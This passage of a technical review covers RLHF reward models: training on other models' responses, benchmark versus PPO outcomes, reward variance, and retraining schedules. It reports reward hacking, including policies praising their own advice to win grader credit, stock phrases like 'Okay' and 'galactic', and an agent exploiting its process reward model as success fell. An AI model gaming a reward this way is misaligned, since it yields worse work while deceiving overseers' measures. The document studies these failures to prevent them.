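Strong models' answers are good examples of what to reward but may contain few of the faults that a policy develops in training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes new criteria from the policy's own responses. Before each update, o3-mini compares responses from the current policy with responses from its starting or previous version and turns the differences into extra criteria. One fault the method is meant to catch is self-praise, where a response describes its own advice as highly relevant and the grader gives it credit for the claim. A rubric written before training is unlikely to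 penalise this, because nobody has seen the policy do it yet.

With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, Rezaei and colleagues' method improved results by up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics. They didn't compare it with rubrics refined on foreign responses. The two methods look complementary, since refining on foreign responses finds qualities the policy lacks, while Rezaei and colleagues' method finds tricks the policy has picked up.

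### Coding agents, where tests supply the labels

Using rubrics avoids training directly on foreign responses. Coding agents are a favourable case for testing direct training, because the same software tests can label any model's attempt as a success or failure.

*SWE-RM* compares three sources of training attempts for two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. Matched attempts come from the policy the reward model will score, and foreign attempts come from Claude Sonnet 4. The reward model reads the full record of an attempt, including the agent's commands and their output, and estimates the probability that the attempt solved the task. The researchers tested it on 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

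They report three measures. One is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two attempts can be at different tasks.

Calibration error compares scores with actual success rates. The researchers sort attempts into ten bins by score and compute

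$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|a_m - c_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, $a_m$ is the share that succeeded and $c_m$ is the average score. If attempts that score 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, their bin has a gap of 0.3. Lower is better.

Best-of-32 is the share of tasks solved when the reward model picks one of the 32 attempts.

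| Policy | Training attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Matched | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Foreign (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Matched | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Foreign (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
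| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Both | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Replacing the policy's attempts with Claude's in the training data made almost no difference to AUC, and best-of-32 selection solved two fewer tasks out of 500 for each policy. This is the best evidence that a reward model can learn from another model family's responses with little loss in performance. The effect on calibration was less consistent, since training on foreign responses improved it for Flash but more than doubled the error for Max.

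The mixture had the highest AUC for both policies. For Flash it was best on every measure, but for Max the matched attempts gave better calibration and a higher best-of-32 result, 71.0% against 70.2%. That lead is only four tasks, so it may be chance, but it could also reflect a real difference between the measures. A reward model can raise its AUC by learning which tasks are easy, but this doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task. Attempts by two agents might well give a better idea of a task's difficulty than attempts by one.

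The researchers don't report the sizes of the three training sets. If the mixture combined the other two, its advantage could come from having more data. Size had a large effect in a separate experiment, where a reward model trained on 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

Changing the balance of successes and failures from 2:1 to 1:1, with the amount of data fixed, lowered AUC for Flash from 0.805 to 0.782, a slightly larger difference than the gap between mixed and matched attempts. The researchers used 2:1 by default in their later experiments, so the balance probably doesn't explain the differences in the table.

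They didn't train policies with these reward models, but they did with two others that were nearly equal at choosing attempts, improving the results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning progressed steadily with the reward model trained on mixed attempts but collapsed with the one trained only on foreign attempts.

The foreign data probably explains only part of the collapse, because the reward models also differed in their ratio of successes to failures and in where their tasks came from. Their AUCs differed by 0.095. In the table, foreign training scores below the mixture by 0.026 for Flash and 0.023 for Max, so the source of the attempts probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of the 0.095 gap.

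### Earlier and later coding experiments

The SWE-Gym experiment from a year earlier, described in the previous section, was less favourable to foreign attempts. Training on them alone gave results about five points worse than training on the mixture. The agent had learned from successful Claude and GPT attempts, which should have made the foreign data more like its own attempts than usual.

Small training sets may explain the different result. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* probably used fewer than 900 foreign attempts. In the later *SWE-RM* experiments, reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew. More candidates mean more chances for an unfamiliar failure to get a high score by mistake. The training method also mattered in SWE-Gym, where updating only a small set of added parameters,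 instead of the whole model, raised the result for the mixture from 27.2% to 29.8%.

A reward model released alongside an agent isn't necessarily the best one for that agent, or even a matched one. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried the same reward models on several agents, as part of a selection process that also runs tests. The R2E-Gym agent solved 46.56% of tasks with R2E-Gym's reward model and 49.70% with the one from DeepSWE, a different project. DeepSWE's own agent also did better with DeepSWE's reward model, solving 59.26% of tasks compared with 57.95% with R2E-Gym's. According to *SWE-RM*, R2E-Gym's reward model was trained on attempts by Claude 3.5, so it was foreign to the R2E-Gym agent despite the shared name. The comparison suggests that a better reward model can make up for a poor match, but Han and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the training attempts'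 source.

Recent work hasn't settled whether responses from other models help when training sets are larger. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a reward model on about 119,000 attempts, all by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Its accuracy on held-out attempts by the same agent rose from 57% to 78%. They list mixing attempts from different models as future work.

### One reward model for several policies

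A developer who supervises several policies must mix sources to match the training data to all of them. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) measured what each added source contributes. They studied agents that handle customer service, call software functions or diagnose simulated patients. Their model, Precog-RM, predicts whether an attempt will succeed, and they varied which of three models' attempts it trained on: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini.

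Precog-RM turns each attempt into a point in a learned space. It evaluates a new attempt by comparing its distance to the average of four successful attempts at the same task with its distance to the average of four failed ones. The table averages the AUCs that Gill and colleagues report for the three policies on tasks that weren't in Precog-RM's training data.

| Models that wrote the training attempts | Mean AUC |
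|---|---|
| One foreign model | 0.795 |
| Two foreign models | 0.835 |
| The policy alone | 0.858 |
| The policy and one foreign model | 0.867 |
| All three | 0.865 |

Training on one foreign model's attempts lowered AUC by 0.063 compared with training on the policy's own attempts. Adding a second foreign model recovered almost two-thirds of that loss. Adding one foreign model's attempts to the policy's own raised AUC in five of six cases and lowered it by only 0.001 in the other. The average gain was about 0.01.

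Gill and colleagues attribute the benefit of a second foreign model to diversity alone, because all the models attempted the same tasks. That may be too strong, since a second model also adds attempts. It may add usable tasks too, because Gill and colleagues discarded tasks that a model always passed or always failed. On the customer service benchmark, this filter left 28 test tasks for DeepSeek and 41 for GPT-5-mini.

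The results probably also understate the loss for an ordinary reward model. Precog-RM is given eight labelled attempts by the policy it is scoring before it scores any others, so even the foreign-trained versions get some matched data. Training on responses from a variety of models didn't help with unfamiliar kinds of task either. Precog-RM did no better than an untrained version on benchmarks missing from its training data.

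Gill and colleagues then used it to train a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, on customer service tasks. They stopped an attempt early when the prediction of its outcome passed a confidence threshold, and used that prediction as the reward. In one setting, the labelled examples came only from Qwen3-8B's own completed attempts, and the trained policy passed 32.8% of test tasks. With the same threshold, but starting from examples by Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, it passed 28.3%. This gap is weak evidence against foreign examples, because results varied by several points between runs and because the foreign examples also allowed early stopping from the first step, so more of the rewards were predictions instead of real outcomes.

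*SWE-RM* gives a broader test of a mixed reward model. Its final version trained on about 100,000 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Qwen3-Coder models. The researchers then used it to choose among attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which had written none of the training attempts. With this selection, OpenHands-LM-32B solved 48.8% of tasks, compared with 44.6% for the best of the earlier methods they tested. Much of that lead may come from the larger training set, since the earlier reward models of known data size used only a few thousand attempts.

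Foreign responses are therefore most likely to help when the policy is too weak to write good answers, when tests can label every model's work by the same standard, or when one reward model has to serve several policies. These are mostly reasons to add foreign responses to the policy's own. Replacing the policy's responses looks safe only with plenty of data and reliable tests, and even then the evidence comes from a single ablation that didn't include policy training.

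## Can a benchmark score show whether a reward model suits a given policy?

A developer who downloads a reward model can usually look up its benchmark score, but not its accuracy on responses from the policy it will supervise. Public benchmarks test reward models on responses from many models, so nearly all of the test responses are foreign to any one policy. In the experiments so far, benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results poorly, although very low scores do identify reward models too weak to use.

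*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark and tests it against both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones and must score the good one highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The responses came from twenty models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude.

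Malik and colleagues scored eight models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A benchmark whose responses all came from one model family would therefore favour reward models from that family, which is the reason for using a wide pool of models.

### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

The policy in both tests was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. For best-of-N, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

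PPO training takes far more compute, so Malik and colleagues ran it with only 17 reward models. They varied the model each was built on, its training data and its training settings. The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, with responses from a wide pool of models that includes Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. The Skywork data has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained by DPO on the Tulu data averaged 60.3.

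| Reward model built on | Training data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

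The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine in the top row, a 19-point range in benchmark score made almost no difference to PPO results, and the reward model that scored 55.6 produced the best policy of all.

Excluding the three reward models with flipped labels, the benchmark score correlates at about 0.66 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results. The negative correlation partly reflects which reward models Malik and colleagues chose to test, so it doesn't mean that a higher score makes PPO worse. But a developer who chose the top-scoring reward model from this list would have ended up with the worst of the 14 policies.

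Choosing a reward model by other benchmarks would have led to similar choices. The Llama-based reward models also had the three highest scores on the original RewardBench, between 88.6 and 89.3, while the nine in the top row scored between 76.2 and 85.9.

### Shared lineage is not the same as matched responses

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as its policy. Their cleanest evidence compares reward models that were all trained on both datasets for one epoch at the same learning rate. The one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT raised the policy's score by 6.3 points, while two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it by 0.4 and 1.7 points. The gap remained when they repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty.

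Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off policy" because of their lineage. All three reward models were trained on the same responses, so the comparison isolates the effect of lineage and doesn't show what matched responses would contribute. The two lineages are also closer than the result might suggest, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training. The PPO runs used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer (its way of splitting text into units), so they don't show the effect of a reward model from an unrelated family.

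The Skywork rows come closer to testing whether the source of the training responses matters, because only the Tulu data is known to include responses from the policy itself. With the same settings, the policy scored 58.5 after PPO with the Skywork-only reward model, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 with two reward models trained only on Tulu data. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower score to prompts, since PPO used the Tulu prompts. But the responses and the amount of data also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the source of the responses.

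It is unclear why lineage matters this much. The Llama-based reward models were better at picking among the policy's own responses, so the problem doesn't seem to be how they scored the starting policy's responses. They may have been less accurate on the responses the policy wrote later in PPO training. PPO also trains a value model, a second network that predicts the reward, and developers often start it from the reward model. If Malik and colleagues did so, changing the reward model's lineage also changed the value model's starting weights. A third possibility is that the scores were in the right order but badly spaced, which does no harm in best-of-N but can slow reinforcement learning.

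### Reward models trained on different mixtures

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports an experiment that instead fixes the lineage and varies the responses. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on example answers. Every reward model started from this fine-tuned model and trained on the same UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers replaced UltraFeedback's responses with a pair from the policy for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those prompts. ArmoRM, a gold reward model, labelled all the pairs.

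They then measured pairwise accuracy on new prompts, once with pairs from the policy and once with pairs from UltraFeedback, which stood in for a public benchmark.

| Policy-matched share of training prompts | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
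| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

A developer who chose among the five reward models by UltraFeedback accuracy would pick the one trained with no matched data, which is the least accurate on the policy's own pairs. The model trained only on matched data has the lowest UltraFeedback accuracy, but it is the most accurate on the policy's own pairs, where the reward model will be used.

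These figures also include a second reward model for comparison, which most studies of accuracy lack. The reward model trained only on foreign responses fell from 76.2% on UltraFeedback's pairs to 58.7% on the policy's, a drop of 17.5 points. The one trained entirely on the policy's pairs reached only 66.0% on them. So 10.2 points of the drop come from the policy's pairs being harder to judge, and the other 7.3 come from training on foreign responses. Prompts, labels and lineage were the same throughout, which makes this the cleanest estimate so far of the accuracy lost to foreign training data.

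Matching half the prompts recovered 5.3 of the 7.3 points on the policy's pairs and lowered the score on UltraFeedback's pairs by only 0.4 points. Matching the last quarter of prompts added just 0.4 points on the policy's pairs and lowered the UltraFeedback score by 10.2.

The exact sizes may not hold for current models. Pythia-2.8B is a weak policy, and many of UltraFeedback's responses come from much stronger models, so the distribution shift was probably larger than a developer would face when using data from a comparable model.

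### Reward variance

The last column of the table measures how far apart a reward model spaces the policy's responses to the same prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$. Since accuracy ignores these gaps, a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have a variance close to zero.

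Suppose a policy gives one of four responses to a prompt, each with 25% probability. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly the same score. Another gives them widely spaced scores but swaps the best two.

| Response | True reward | Compressed scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
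| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.1 |

In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per response, reinforcement learning changes each parameter at a rate of

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big).$$

With the compressed scores, response D is only 0.015 above average, so its parameter rises at a rate of 0.004. With the spread-out scores, the rate is 0.05, even though that reward model scores D too low. At the start of training, the policy's average true reward rises 24 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

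Without a KL penalty, the spread-out scores eventually lose their advantage. They lead the policy to write C every time, for a true reward of 0.6, while the compressed scores would lead it to write D, for a true reward of 0.8. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts, so the policy may never reach either outcome.

For language models in general, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to increase the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

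Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance, but it also magnifies the noise in the updates, which are estimated from a limited number of sampled responses. The researchers tried this, and the trends didn't change. Because rescaling alone changes the variance, they put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing variances.

### What happened when the policies trained

The researchers trained the Pythia policy three times with each of the five reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. They added a sixth reward model, made by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. It was 100% accurate and had a variance of 0.111.

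They plot the gains in gold reward instead of tabulating them, but only one ranking of the reward models fits the rank correlations they report after the first pass through the prompts. The reward model with 50% matched data produced the largest gain, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, and then the compressed gold model. Some of the gaps may be small. The reward model with no matched data came last, although it did best on UltraFeedback. The researchers note that reward models with this profile also tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the scores.

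The gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's pairs, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The −0.28 is due to the compressed gold model. Among the five trained reward models, accuracy on the policy's pairs and reward variance rise together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them improved the policy. A developer choosing among ordinary reward models would have done well with either measure.

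A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise by as much. The best of the four reward models depended on the policy, so no single ranking of them could have been right for all the policies.

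### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of a number, show the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which score similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests.

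In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the reasoning reward models were more accurate on a static test but generally no better at training a policy. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak with a reward model that answered immediately than with one that reasoned first. The task was creative writing, and the static test consisted entirely of human-written stories from Reddit, not policy responses.

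The researchers also saved one reasoning reward model at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step version produced the better policy, so the standard practice of keeping the most accurate checkpoint would have led a developer to choose the worse one.

The evidence for the seven-to-one result is weaker than the count suggests. The gold model that judged the policies answers immediately, as do the reward models that did well, so it may share their preferences. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of reward model also had different training methods. Foreign stories are a plausible reason the static test failed, but these results don't establish that they were the cause.

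### Some mistakes do little harm

Accuracy may also predict badly because it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If the average is 0.6 and the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.4, the order is wrong, but neither response gains much probability. A mistake can even help when a policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes an excellent one. An accurate reward model can lead that policy to settle on the mediocre response for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay.

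They therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a mistake when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. Computing it requires samples from the policy, but no labels for them.

To test it, they trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They measured each reward model's accuracy on preference examples from the policy's training set. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, both on these examples and on RewardBench 2. But the rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative.

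Shang and colleagues report one result that counts against the idea that foreign text spoils these predictions. Giving more weight to examples that the policy was more likely to write didn't consistently help. But the weights were mild, because they used the average probability per token to avoid penalising long responses. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer that the policy is 190 million times as likely to write as the foreign model is, such a weight would differ by only 10% between the two models. Reweighting foreign responses this mildly is a poor substitute for collecting the policy's own.

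A benchmark designed for a narrower use may better predict downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Labelling a sample of the policy's own pairs

A developer can measure matched accuracy directly, for a small fraction of what a new training set costs. The test requires about 500 prompts like those that reinforcement learning will use. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the people or model whose preferences matter choose the better one. Each candidate reward model then scores the same pairs.

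If a reward model is right on 70% of 500 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.040,$$

so its true accuracy is probably between 66% and 74%. With 100 pairs the margin is 9 points, and getting it down to 2 points takes about 2,000. In the Pythia experiment, the all-matched and all-foreign reward models differed by 7.3 points on the policy's pairs, which 500 labels would usually be enough to detect.

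Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference in their scores. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 500 pairs, and one is right on 60 of those and the other on 40. The difference is 4 points, with a margin of 3.9 points. If each reward model had its own set of 500 pairs, the margin would be about 5.7 points.

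The result means little without comparing it with other reward models' accuracies on the same pairs. An accuracy of 66% was the highest of any Pythia reward model on that policy's pairs, even though it is well below a benchmark score of 76%. Labelling mistakes also pull accuracies towards 50%. If one label in ten is wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% will appear to be 74% accurate, and the measured gap between any two reward models will shrink by a fifth.

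Where an answer key exists, labelling the answers takes almost no work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used one to check two rewards built on the same base model and calibrated on the same four models' answers. On the policy's own answers, their calibration errors were 0.074 and 0.141. Tests on the other models' answers could not have been relied on to reveal this difference. The same check could have been run on the three reward models in the Meta mathematics experiment, each of which did well in validation on answers from the model that wrote its training responses.

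Measuring reward variance requires no labels. The developer samples several responses per prompt from the policy, puts the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and compares how much each model's scores vary across responses to the same prompt.

Even so, a sample from the starting policy can miss serious faults. If the policy writes a worthless response once in 1,000 samples and the reward model overrates it, the 1,000 responses in the test have a 37% chance of not including it, but it will still turn up during reinforcement learning. One way to look for such responses is to sample 64 responses to each prompt and label only the one the reward model scores highest. If the reward model always ranked the worthless response first, it would be labeled for about 31 of 500 prompts.

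The sample test would probably also have approved the Llama-based reward models that failed in PPO, since they were good at choosing among the policy's own responses. In *SWE-RM*, too, two reward models that were nearly equal at selection had very different effects in reinforcement learning. The sample is therefore best used to narrow the candidates to two or three after a benchmark has removed the weakest. A short training run with each, followed by fresh labels on the policy's new responses, then tests the reward model's effect in training, which neither the benchmark nor the sample measures. Malik and colleagues suggest another option for developers who can train their own reward model, which is to copy the recipe of a high-scoring one but start from a model in the policy's lineage.

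## How often must comparisons be regenerated, and what does that cost?

No experiment has established how often a developer should collect new comparisons. Published schedules range from weekly to roughly monthly rounds, and in small experiments most of the benefit comes within the first three rounds. The cost depends mainly on whether humans or an AI judge label the pairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates $1 to $10 or more for each human preference, so labeling 50,000 pairs would cost at least $50,000. With an AI judge, the whole round could cost about $1,000 or less.

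Most RLHF implementations gather preferences once, from fixed policies, and train the reward model on that one dataset, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

### How a matched reward model goes stale

Gao and colleagues' experiment showed that even a reward model trained on matched comparisons can be overoptimised, meaning that the scores it gives keep rising after the responses have started to get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that this often happens when the reward model stays fixed.

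Suppose a reward model mistakenly adds 2 points to any response with a certain flaw and scores all other responses equally. If the starting policy produces the flaw once in 10,000 responses, a dataset of 50,000 pairs has only about ten with exactly one flawed response, and those ten labels have little effect on the average loss. With $\beta = 0.25$, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a flawed response by $e^{2/0.25}$, or about 3,000, so the flaw appears in 23% of its responses. A new batch of 50,000 pairs from this policy would contain about 17,700 with exactly one flawed response, which is plenty to correct the mistake.

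Real habits can spread just as far. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The reward models' scores kept rising, but the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing benchmark from 58.9 to 54.8. The experiment doesn't show how long a matched reward model stays reliable, because Baldo and colleagues don't say that either reward model was trained on this policy's responses.

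### The rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic to keep a reward model up to date. The team trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added those comparisons to the existing ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process. They updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

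Bai and colleagues compared two training runs in a controlled test, with the same settings and the same amount of preference data. One run used 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the initial model, the initial model with a reward model picking the best responses (usually from 16), and the later policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed-data run, though the paper plots the advantage without stating its size.

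Only a third of the mixture came from the later policies, so the test doesn't show how much that third contributed. The prompts also differed, because each run took most of its human-written prompts from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the newer labels better.

One experiment on how long a reward model remains reliable used two reward models, trained on separate halves of the data. A policy was optimised against the first, and the second was used to check its progress. The two agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 responses, after which the first gave higher scores. The first had probably become unreliable before then, since two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

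*Llama 2* (2023) reports a larger effort by Meta, with more than 1.4 million human comparisons collected in 14 batches and five successive versions of the chat model. Annotators worked in weekly batches and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta's stated reason is that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts producing responses unlike those in its training data. The paper doesn't measure this fall, so it is evidence of what Meta's engineers believed and paid for. At Lambert's rates, the 1.4 million comparisons would cost $1.4 million to $14 million.

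### Recent tests of repeated retraining

A later Meta project measured the benefit of retraining. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. About once a month, the team added a batch of human comparisons to the reward model's training data. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on comparisons based on existing conversations in three new batches, before and after it trained on them.

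| New batch (2024) | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 14.9 |
| 18 November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 16.8 |
| 29 December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 12.3 |

October's pairs don't seem to have been harder to judge than September's, since each month's reward model was about equally accurate on its own month's pairs (72.5% for September and 72.1% for October). By the split used earlier for foreign data, almost all of the September model's 15.3-point drop came from its outdated training data. This assumes that Nie and colleagues kept the test pairs out of training.

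The policy's drift may explain only part of that loss. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three batches, so nearly all of the drop came within a month. Steady drift would probably have caused a gradual decline. Differences between batches may also have contributed, since the conversations changed and some responses came from other models in a pool or from prompted rewrites.

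Nie and colleagues also report a case of overoptimisation in a live product. On user traffic, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a week-long test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. A limit like this ends a round based on how far the policy has moved, which makes more sense than ending it after a fixed number of weeks. However, engagement is a narrow measure of quality, and another product would need its own limit.

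Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, separate the effect of fresh responses from that of more data. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a gold reward model labelled the pairs. In one version, they trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 pairs and restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model each round. The fourth-round policy did much better than the first-round policy, especially at high KL divergence, where the first policy's gold score collapsed. Both rounds used the same amount of data, so the newer responses must have made the difference.

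Keeping the pairs from every round worked better still, but that version had four times as much data by the end, and Wolf and colleagues didn't compare it with 4,000 pairs from the starting policy. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Regenerating comparisons more often appears to help more. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a Gemini-based reward model in place of human annotators. One schedule collected every comparison from the starting policy. Another retrained the reward model and policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. The researchers report that the improvement grows as the interval shrinks, but that retraining from scratch so often takes too much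 compute. Making small updates to the existing models avoids this problem.

Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of 200,000 comparisons from the starting policy. At Lambert's rates, that would save $180,000 to $1.8 million on human labels. Fresh responses account for only part of the saving, because the method also selects the pairs whose labels are likely to be most informative.

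### An agent that exploited its process reward model

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama agent on household tasks in a text game. A process reward model, trained on the agent's own attempts (rollouts), predicted how likely each action was to lead to success. With 10,000 rollouts, the agent could still exploit the reward model. After 400 steps, its success rate started to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward kept rising.

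Choudhury suggests that too few rollouts could be one cause of the exploitation, and also trained a reward model on 70,000 rollouts. But the paper doesn't report how the process reward changed when an agent was trained with that model, so we can't tell whether more data prevented it.

Repeated rounds raised the agent's success rate on unfamiliar games from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%, with a reward model trained on the latest agent's rollouts in each round. The last gain amounts to about three games. Choudhury attributes the plateau within each round to overoptimisation. Even after the first-round plateau, using the old reward model to choose among 16 possible actions at each turn raised the agent's success rate from 73.9% to 84.3%. The same method added only three points for the starting agent, whose rollouts the reward model had been trained on. A reward model that no longer improves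 a policy through training may therefore still be useful for selecting its actions.

New labels can also fail to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad behaviors they had found, but the policy still exploited it. Correcting known flaws doesn't help with flaws that the policy hasn't exploited yet.

### A budget for 50,000 pairs

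Suppose a developer wants 50,000 new pairs and each response is 500 tokens long. The policy has to generate

$$50{,}000 \times 2 \times 500 = 50 \text{ million tokens}.$$

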